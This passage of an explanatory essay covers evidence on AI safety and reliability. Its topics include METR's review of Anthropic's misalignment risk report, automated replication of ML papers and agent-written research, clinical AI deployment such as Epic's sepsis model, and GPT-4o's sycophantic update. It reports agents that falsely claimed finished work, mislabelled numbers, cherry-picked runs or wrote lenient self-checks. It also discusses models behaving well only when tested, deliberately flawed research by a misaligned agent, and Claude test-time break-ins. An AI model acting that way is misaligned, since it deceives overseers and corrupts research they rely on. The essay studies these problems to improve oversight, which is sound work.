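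None of the four arguments is strong enough on its own to justify "very unlikely". Several weak arguments can together justify a confident conclusion if they would fail for different reasons, but some of these could fail for the same reason. If models recognise tests and behave well in them, the assessment of the current models and much of the reassuring experience with earlier ones would both be unreliable evidence.

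In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers read the private version of the report, and their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

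The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the private report, so they didn't test the models for it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed, which makes the review more credible. But even a rarely used veto can create publication bias, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocked.

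### Being right on insufficient evidence

METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating and disagreed on what justified it. The difference is easy to miss in a headline, but it determines what the rating implies for the next model. Roughly, a catastrophe of this kind requires three things to go wrong together:

risk = (chance that the model is misaligned) × (chance that a misaligned model is able to cause a catastrophe) × (chance that safeguards fail to stop it).

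Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of misalignment is 10%, the chance that a misaligned model is capable enough is 0.1%, and safeguards fail half the time. The risk is then 1 in 20,000. A sceptic who puts the chance of misalignment at 50% gets 1 in 4,000, which is still low, so disagreement about the alignment evidence doesn't change the conclusion much.

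If a later model is much more capable and the second number rises to 20%, the first person's estimate becomes 1% and the sceptic's 5%. The evidence about alignment hasn't changed, but it now matters a great deal, and it is the part that METR found inadequate. A reader who took the July rating as proof that Anthropic can align its models would be wrong to extend it to the later model.

METR had reached a similar verdict earlier in the year on a different claim. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility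 of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating all of it.

On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. The claim was probably true all along. But some of the best evidence for it came from months of public use, so Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. If the claim had been false, people would have found out during those months from the harm the model caused.

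### How often outsiders check

Anthropic at least had outside reviewers, whereas none of the ten papers in Navaie's July 2026 pilot study cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety tests, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

Navaie's upper limit of 27.8% comes from Wilson's formula, which for zero cases out of n gives z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and two coders. If 30 papers also contained no independent checks, the limit would fall to about 11%. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed.

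Navaie argues that even the upper limit is enough to show that independent checks aren't common. That is fair if the ten papers are typical, but such a small sample can't establish that they are. In the field's favour, nine of the ten papers openly discussed their limitations or remaining risks, far more than had independent checks. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

Preparing for an outside check can reveal problems that a developer's own search missed, as it did with Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three break-ins. Staff then discovered a set of records the search had missed while they were collecting material for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access,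 and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is far stronger evidence than the first search, although it depends on a Claude model noticing misconduct by other Claude models.

### Whether alignment is close to solved

The disagreement over METR's review is part of a larger one, including among researchers at Anthropic, about how hard alignment will be. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, considers the problem hard and unsolved. Jan Leike has argued that it increasingly looks solvable, which does not imply that anyone has solved it yet.

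In September 2026, CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The researcher, Hubinger, was giving a personal estimate for the next decade, and he also judged current models to be low-risk. The two statements are compatible because they are about different systems. Today's models may be safe to use because they are too weak to do great harm, or because people can still check most of their work, but a much more capable successor would have neither advantage.

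Good behaviour by current models does little to settle whether alignment is easy or hard. Suppose good behaviour is 95% likely if alignment is fairly easy, and 90% likely if alignment is hard but the difficulties only appear in stronger systems. Observing it then multiplies the odds that alignment is fairly easy by 0.95/0.90, or less than 1.06. An optimist and a pessimist could read the same excellent system card and barely change their opinions.

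An experiment is more useful if optimists and pessimists expect different results. One team could secretly train a flaw into some models but not others, and a second team could try to identify the flawed ones. Pessimists would have reason to reconsider if the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, even when the models had information about the tests, and optimists would if it started to fail. Both sides would have to say beforehand what success rate would change their minds, because otherwise the losing side could explain the result away.

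One could still object that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. The August report reflects some of this difficulty. Anthropic's experience with adversarially designed training led it only to a judgment of "somewhat unlikely", which falls far short of showing that the problem is solved.

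## Rerunning experiments and checking research written by AI

Independent checks are rare partly because they take weeks of skilled work for little reward. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves, have greatly reduced that work. In 2026, several groups used them to rerun or inspect hundreds of conference papers. But agents now write research papers too, and those need checking.

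### What a rerun can show

Researchers may call a result "reproducible" when they have answered any one of three different questions.

| Question | How to check | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code give the reported number? | Run the authors' code on their data | The published record is incomplete or wrong |
| Does the number recur on new data? | Repeat the experiment on fresh data | The result depended on the original data |
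| Does the number support the claim? | Test other explanations for it | The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the number is right |

The systems that did well on the argument test passed the first check, because Rodrigues and colleagues got almost the same scores again, but failed the third, because the scores came from cues in the wording. On ImageNet, the result of the second check depended on the claim, because new images lowered the models' accuracy but hardly changed their ranking.

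A program that won't run is the weakest evidence against a result, since the finding may be true and the authors may have left out a file. A clearly different number from a program that does run is more worrying, although whoever reran it may have used the wrong settings.

A successful rerun can also be misleading. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out that a paper's original code may contain bugs that improve the results, and anyone who runs the same code will get those improved results too. If nobody can obtain the result without that code, the paper may also have failed to explain what made the method work. Writing new code from the published description tests for both problems, and is how Kohrt found the bug in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

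### Rerunning the papers of ICML 2026

SAI, a company that reviews research, examined the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks, which made up fewer than 1% of submissions. SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims. According to Huxiu, it completed 105 reruns. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

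Huxiu counts the eight papers out of all 105 reruns. Another Chinese article, by 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* ("AI checks 100 years of papers: 99.2% in top venues have problems"), counts them out of 92, the number of papers with at least five checkable claims. The smaller total is probably right, because SAI reported separate results for papers with at least one, three or five such claims. Eight papers are 9% of 92 and 8% of 105, so the choice makes little difference.

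What counts as a failure matters more. SAI scored each paper by the share of its checkable claims that the rerun reproduced, and the median score was 28% to 30%. This counts as failures any experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Without them, the median rises to between 42% and 50%. For example, if a paper makes ten checkable claims and SAI manages to test six and reproduce three, the paper scores 30% by the first method and 50% by the second.

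Much of the shortfall therefore came from experiments that SAI couldn't finish, which doesn't show that their results were false. But in a typical paper, about half of the claims SAI did test failed to reproduce. Neither Huxiu nor 程 mentions anyone confirming these mismatches, so some may be the AI system's mistakes.

One paper's main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another contained a table of scores from a judging model, but its code included neither that model nor any program that could have produced the table. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

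AI agents reduce the labour needed to rerun an experiment, but not the cost of computing. SAI estimated that 17 of the 105 reruns would each cost more than $100,000 at public cloud prices, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Nearly 40% of the 168 papers had no public code, so they ran no risk of a failed rerun. This gives researchers a reason not to release their code.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried a cheaper approach in its *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a challenge that ran from 15 July to 2 August. Anyone could choose an accepted paper, have a coding agent try to reproduce it and publish a log of the attempt. An automated judge then assessed each claim. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers, about a third of those accepted.

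The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. A paper can count toward both figures. Many attempts were inconclusive, often because participants lacked the necessary files or could test a method only on a small scale.

Both percentages are hard to interpret because the papers had about 16 claims each. One verified claim out of 16 is a low standard, and only 266 papers (12%) passed on every claim. One rejected claim out of 16 can also easily be a mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects a true claim with probability e, the chance that it rejects at least one of k true claims is

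1 − (1 − e)ᵏ,

assuming its mistakes are independent. With k = 16, an error rate of just 1.6% would give 23% of papers a rejected claim even if every claim were true.

Authors confirmed several of the findings and began corrections, so the rejections weren't all mistakes. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that trained on a different objective from the one in the paper's theory. In another case, padding, the filler that makes texts the same length, had distorted the evaluation. However, some supposed falsifications were found wrong on review, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

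Participants also chose their own papers, and the organisers offered $500 in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result. The challenge is therefore better evidence that public checking can find and correct errors than it is of how common errors are.

### Comparing papers with their code

Reading a program takes far fewer resources than rerunning a large experiment. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 experimental papers at random from the conference's main track. Their system, AuditOwl, compares a paper's claims with its code, then tries to refute its own findings. It wrote small programs to check about half of the findings it kept.

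AuditOwl found code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them, with a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of the discrepancies as medium or high severity. It could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. The most common problems were missing code and differences between what the paper described and what the code did.

Eleven machine learning researchers then reviewed 120 of the findings. They judged two to be wrong and ten to be trivial, which is strong evidence that most of the discrepancies are real. They didn't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl had missed. A discrepancy can also be real without changing a paper's conclusion. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of Stanford slides, warns that the share of sampled findings that are correct doesn't measure how common errors are in the papers.

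The same caution applies to a study from late 2025 that 程 describes. The study used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, without judging whether the work was new or important. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

About 83% of the checker's findings were correct, so roughly 0.8 of the 4.7 were false alarms. That would flag many papers that contain no mistakes, so the 99.2% figure overstates the problem. But the checker also missed about 40% of real mistakes. More than half of the mistakes it found were in mathematics and formulas, and many such mistakes don't affect a result. The more relevant figure is 30.8%, the share of the NeurIPS papers with at least one mistake that could change how a reader interprets the results.

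The rise to 5.9 is a warning sign, but it could have several causes. Researchers may have become more careless, or papers may have become longer, with more formulas to get wrong. Counting mistakes per page or per formula would help separate these explanations.

Similar problems occur outside machine learning. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun 4,452 sets of data and code from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. All of these articles had published data and code, so sharing code lets others check whether it matches the article but doesn't guarantee that it does.

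### How far to trust an AI checker

AI checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well they find errors in studies of public policy. Early in 2025, the best models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found five in six, and in July one model found 99% of the errors in tests that had one error each. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

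A checker that finds 99% of errors can still be wrong in most of the alarms it raises. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an older model to measure how often alarms were right, so they don't report both figures for the same checker. The difference between the two figures matters most when errors are rare, for the reason Ioannidis gave about positive findings. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. If it catches 99% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it will raise about 69 alarms, of which only about 20 will be right.

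A reviewer still has far less to check with 69 alarms than with 1,000 claims. The Stanford slides cite a 1991 article in *Mathematical Programming* that said referees need not reproduce the results they review. AI can do much of the work of reproducing results, as long as a person examines the alarms before anyone accuses an author of a mistake.

### Papers written by AI agents

Agents can also carry out a research project and write it up. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Into the Unknown*, using 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, materials science and plasma physics. Ten scientists, nearly all with present or past ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each follow-up would have to achieve. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method could tolerate before its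 answers failed.

Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions for success. They had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, then judged each paper four times on whether it described the work honestly, whether it included everything required, and whether it met the scientist's standard.

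No paper passed all three checks, and 114 of the 135 failed the first, which Lee and colleagues call integrity.

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Each of the other six | 0 of 15 | 54–67% | 44–71% |

In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it hadn't done. Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the program had calculated them.

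Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agents had checked their own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to confirm that everything was complete, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan, so the program reported that 41 out of 41 runs had finished.

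The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule under which a paper failed if it missed any one of its roughly 18 integrity criteria. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 104 would have failed. The study also did not compare these papers with papers written by people. AuditOwl found discrepancies between text and code in most of the NeurIPS papers it examined, so many papers by people might fail the same test.

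The judge may also have favoured its own papers, because it was the same model as the best-performing agent. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism alone doesn't explain their lead. But it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six. If Claude had judged all 135 papers at the same rates, very roughly 85 would have failed instead of 114, so the headline figure depends a lot on the judge.

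### Real numbers in the wrong place

A paper that contradicts its own records may contain invented results or real results with the wrong labels. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and had people look for each one in the agent's files. Of the 211 that were reported results, 53 couldn't be traced to the right source. Of those 53, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. Agents had reported a standard deviation as an average, one seed's score as the mean of several, and a baseline's result as the new method's. The other six weren't in the files, though an agent may have calculated some of them without saving the work.

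Mislabelling can do as much damage as invention, since a baseline's score under the new method's name can create an advance that never happened. It is also harder to detect. Simply searching the files for a reported number accepted at least 87% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also checks the context:

1. It takes a number from the paper, along with the set of words around it, C.
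2. It finds entries in the result files that round to the same number. Each entry has its own set of words, E, from its label and file name.
3. It scores the match between the two sets as |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|), which is high when they share many words and few are left over.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. It certifies the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy's.

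One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749, which the program certified after finding 0.87487 in the files under "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the program didn't certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 had the right source. But it certified only about a third of the correctly sourced numbers, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were also correctly sourced. An uncertified number, like code that won't run, is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence of a false result. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same task to a language model, it recognised nearly all of the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program.

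A correctly labelled number can mislead too if the agent selected it from many. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents in that test ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of their claimed improvement remained without the selection. This is the same mistake as reporting the best of 20 seeds, and an agent can make it much faster than a student can.

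Better record-keeping can prevent some false reports. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a trial in which an agent based on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted eight research tasks. Without any checks, it reported success on all eight and had verifiable evidence for none. A second version looked up the record of each run before accepting a success, and two of the eight claims were unsupported. A third version also required advance approval of the plan for collecting evidence. It blocked one task and completed the other seven with valid records.

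Eight tasks are too few to establish a failure rate. Even eight results without a false claim would be compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The final check also rejects claims that lack a record, so it necessarily reduces the number of such claims, but it doesn't establish that the recorded experiments were any good. Still, the first version's results are a good reason to ignore an agent's own report of success unless a record supports it.

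*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. The developers of 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

### Learning from a literature of successes

AI agents also learn about science from published papers, which contain more successes than researchers actually had. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that agents could amplify this bias. Chauhan starts from what he calls the null result gap:

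Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true).

In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful, but a large replication project reproduced only about 36% of the findings it tested. If that sample is typical, the gap is about 56 percentage points.

An agent could increase the bias at three stages. When it searches for papers about a hypothesis, it may find more that support the hypothesis than report a failure. When it summarises them, it may leave out doubts. If another model then judges the result, it may give a higher rating to a confident and original story. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together multiply the bias by 2.18.

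The 2.18 is illustrative, because Chauhan based the multipliers loosely on studies of publication and of language models and didn't test a working AI scientist. He also defines each multiplier as at least 1, so the model can't represent a stage that reduces the bias. Agents have no careers to protect, although the people who run them do, so an agent might reduce the bias by publishing its own failures. It might also do so if it were instructed to look for failed replications.

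An AI agent could still plausibly pick up false conclusions from the papers it reads. Psychologists once published many studies supporting ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, but a large study across many laboratories found little support for it. An agent that read only the earlier papers could propose the idea as a promising direction. The same problem can arise in machine learning. Most of the papers that cited Xie's randomly wired networks presented them as a success for architecture search, so a model trained on those citations would learn nearly the opposite of what Xie found.

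Researchers could test the argument directly by giving two copies of an agent the same questions and including the known failures in only one copy's reading. If that copy proposed fewer discredited ideas, researchers could replace Chauhan's assumed numbers with the measured difference.

### Mathematics has a proof checker

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* ("Ten models flop at reproducing papers: PaperBenchX finds where AI research gets stuck") (黄, 2026) reports that some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

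Checking a proof in Lean avoids most of the problems that affect experiments. The result can't depend on a lucky random seed or a leaked test set, and it doesn't matter whether the author is a careful mathematician or a model that exaggerates. Reporting only the successes does no harm either, because a valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz, and the manuscripts offer solutions or progress on 372 of them. If a researcher instead tried 4,000 training methods and reported only the best 372, luck could explain many of the gains.

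Readers still have to find any mistakes in the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. That match is the counterpart of construct validity. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands.

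### Automating alignment research

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, has no checker like Lean. Ding and colleagues contrast formal proof with fields that lack such a checker, where the model's own judgement is often the main evidence that a result is right. This matters because AI companies may soon rely on agents for much of their safety work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers experimental alignment research easier to evaluate than conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a more capable model would behave.

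The experimental part has the same weaknesses as the papers in *Into the Unknown*. Suppose an agent develops a training method to stop a model from deceiving its users. If the agent reports a baseline's failure rate under the wrong name, or leaves out four of the planned tests and then claims that everything is complete, the method could look safe when it isn't. People can catch these errors by comparing the paper with the records. GPT-6-Astra's results suggest that newer agents make fewer of them, although GPT-6-Astra itself judged those results.

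A conclusion may not follow from the results even when they are recorded accurately. For example, an AI agent could run every test and report each number correctly, but still be wrong to conclude that a method will work on a much more capable model. Rerunning the experiment can't check that claim because nobody has built the more capable model yet.

A misaligned agent would be a more serious problem, because it might deliberately produce research that looks sound but isn't. Using a second copy of the agent as the judge would offer little protection if both had the same flaw. Human researchers also make mistakes and have no proof checker. But researchers in different laboratories tend to make different mistakes, whereas a thousand papers by copies of one model could all contain the same one.

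Developers can partly make up for the lack of a proof checker by setting problems whose answers they already know. The test with secretly planted flaws would work for agents as well as for people, though here too a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

People can also check a random sample of the agents' work in depth, choosing it only after the agents have finished so that the agents can't take more care over the papers that people will read. If reviewers examine 30 of 1,000 papers and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the share that are flawed, or about 100 papers. Reviewers would need to examine about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a flawed paper. That is reasonable when the flaw is a mislabelled number, but much less reasonable when it is in an argument about future models, because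 experts like Hubinger and Leike disagree about such arguments even when they work at the same company.

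## Deciding whether a system is ready to be used on people

A score can be accurate, reproducible and honestly reported, and the system behind it can still be useless in a hospital. Whether a tool helps patients depends on who they are, how many of them have the condition it looks for, and what the staff do when it raises an alarm. A careful hospital would take five steps between a good test result and routine use:

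1. External validation. Researchers test the finished system on data from a place, time or population its makers did not use. This exposes a system that has learned the peculiarities of its makers' data.
2. A silent trial. The system runs on current patients, but the staff don't see its output. This shows whether it copes with missing measurements and late laboratory results. It also keeps the evidence clean, because staff who see an alarm order more tests and treatments, which changes who ends up on record as ill.
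3. A controlled trial. Researchers choose at random which patients or hospitals get the system, then compare deaths, length of stay or whatever else matters. An accurate alarm does no good if it arrives after the doctor has acted, and only this step would reveal that reliably.
4. Monitoring. Patients, equipment and medical habits change, so the hospital keeps measuring accuracy after the launch.
5. A way to withdraw. Somebody has the authority to switch the system off, knows what level of performance should trigger that, and has another way to do the job.

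### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the ill people (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 95% of the healthy people (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 ill people, but also 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 people it flags, or about 15%, have the disease.

This is the same calculation as Ioannidis's for positive findings, with ill people in place of true hypotheses. For the same program, the result depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease.

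| Prevalence | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Researchers often test a program on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, because rare cases are hard to collect. In such a test, 95% of this program's alarms would be true. A buyer might expect the same in a clinic where 1% of patients are ill, but only about 16% of the alarms there would be true, even if the program were just as accurate on ill patients and on healthy ones.

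Catching more of the ill people would barely raise the share of alarms that are true, which would be only 17% even with perfect sensitivity. To make half of the alarms true, the developers would have to raise the specificity from 95% to about 99.1%.

Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm leads to. It is worth having a nurse check six or seven patients again to find one who is seriously ill, but 15% is indefensible if an alarm leads to surgery or an arrest. Staff who see mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them all, a problem known as alert fatigue.

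### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it about four times in five.

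*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. About 12% of those alarms were true, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 7% of the cases.

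The design flaw was Epic's definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which is a form of leakage because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

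The model's measured performance depended heavily on when its scores were generated. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a study by Kamran and colleagues that measured an AUC of 0.62 for the original model, but only 0.47 when it counted just the scores from before treatment began. The model in that study therefore did no better than chance during the period when a warning could have helped. Results at other hospitals varied widely, with AUCs as high as 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

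In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and this time the results were broadly in line with Epic's own figures. But most alarms were still false. The table shows the results when the researchers set the cutoff at each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

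| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cutoff score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

MetroHealth had less than half as much sepsis as Michigan, but a larger share of its alarms were true because specificity was much higher there. The cutoffs matter too. Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's cutoff of 14, and Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's. Each hospital therefore has to validate such tools itself, and Wong and colleagues note that many install them without any validation.

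Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. For five and a half months in 2024, the model scored patients on 198,494 visits, and no clinician saw the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. At a cutoff that caught 82% of cases, it would have flagged about one visit in five, and 11% of those alarms would have been true. The typical warning would have come 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues caution that good performance in a silent trial doesn't necessarily mean patients will benefit.

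The evidence of benefit is weak. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying of sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. But they compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Alerts can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no patient's chance of survival improves.

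A small randomised trial at MetroHealth is better evidence. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) studied 598 emergency patients. About half received usual care. For the others, a sepsis warning also appeared in their records and went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. The pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the difference, but the trial shows that an imperfect alarm can be useful when staff respond to it well.

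No study has established how many patients, if any, the first version harmed. The Michigan researchers measured how well it predicted sepsis, and clinicians can still recognise sepsis without an alarm.

### Covid-19 scans

In 2020, when laboratory tests for the coronavirus were scarce, many teams trained programs to recognise Covid-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. Many reported high accuracy and suggested that hospitals could use their programs for diagnosis. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) identified 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020 and examined in detail the 62 that passed their quality checks. They judged none of the 62 models fit for clinical use.

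Much of the trouble came from the data. Some public collections of scans contained images from others, so a team that combined several could end up with the same scan in both its training data and its test set. Some teams took their Covid-19 scans from adults and their comparison scans from children aged one to five, so a program could score well by telling adults from children.

External validation quickly exposed this kind of flaw once researchers tried it. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained programs of the same type and found they did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The programs had relied partly on features such as text markers at the edges of the images.

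Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers, not hospitals, so their review doesn't show how many patients were exposed to a faulty model. It is more certain that hundreds of research teams wasted effort during an emergency. The review also doesn't rule out a useful program, since better data might have produced one.

### Predicting criminality from faces

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom the police had listed as criminals or suspects. The best classifier was right nearly 90% of the time. They concluded that it had found facial features that distinguish criminals from other men.

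The two groups of photographs came from different sources, so the classifier could learn differences that had nothing to do with criminality. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov pointed out in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that the non-criminals in the paper's published examples wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly, while the criminals frowned. Cropping out the collars would not remove the expressions. Bowyer, King and colleagues argued more broadly in *The "Criminality From Face" Illusion* (2020) that any such difference between sources can produce high accuracy even if the classifier has learned nothing about criminality.

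Even perfectly matched photographs would leave a problem of construct validity, because a police record shows whom the authorities caught or suspected, not who committed crimes. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts such predictions among what Raji and colleagues call "conceptually impossible tasks", in which the data have no causal connection to what the system predicts.

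The program is also useless for policing because criminals are rare. In a reply to their critics, Wu and Zhang calculated that if 0.36% of people are criminals, a man the program flagged would have only about a 4% chance of being one.

In 2020, Harrisburg University announced software that it said could predict criminality from a photograph with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. More than 2,000 people signed a letter asking Springer Nature not to publish the research, and Springer Nature said it had already rejected the paper. There is no public evidence that any police force used either program, so neither project shows that deployed systems have caused the harm Biderman and Scheirer warn about.

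### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried its April 2025 update to ChatGPT on real users before releasing it, which is more than most of the Covid-19 researchers had done with patients. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well on offline tests of things like mathematics, programming and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who were given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

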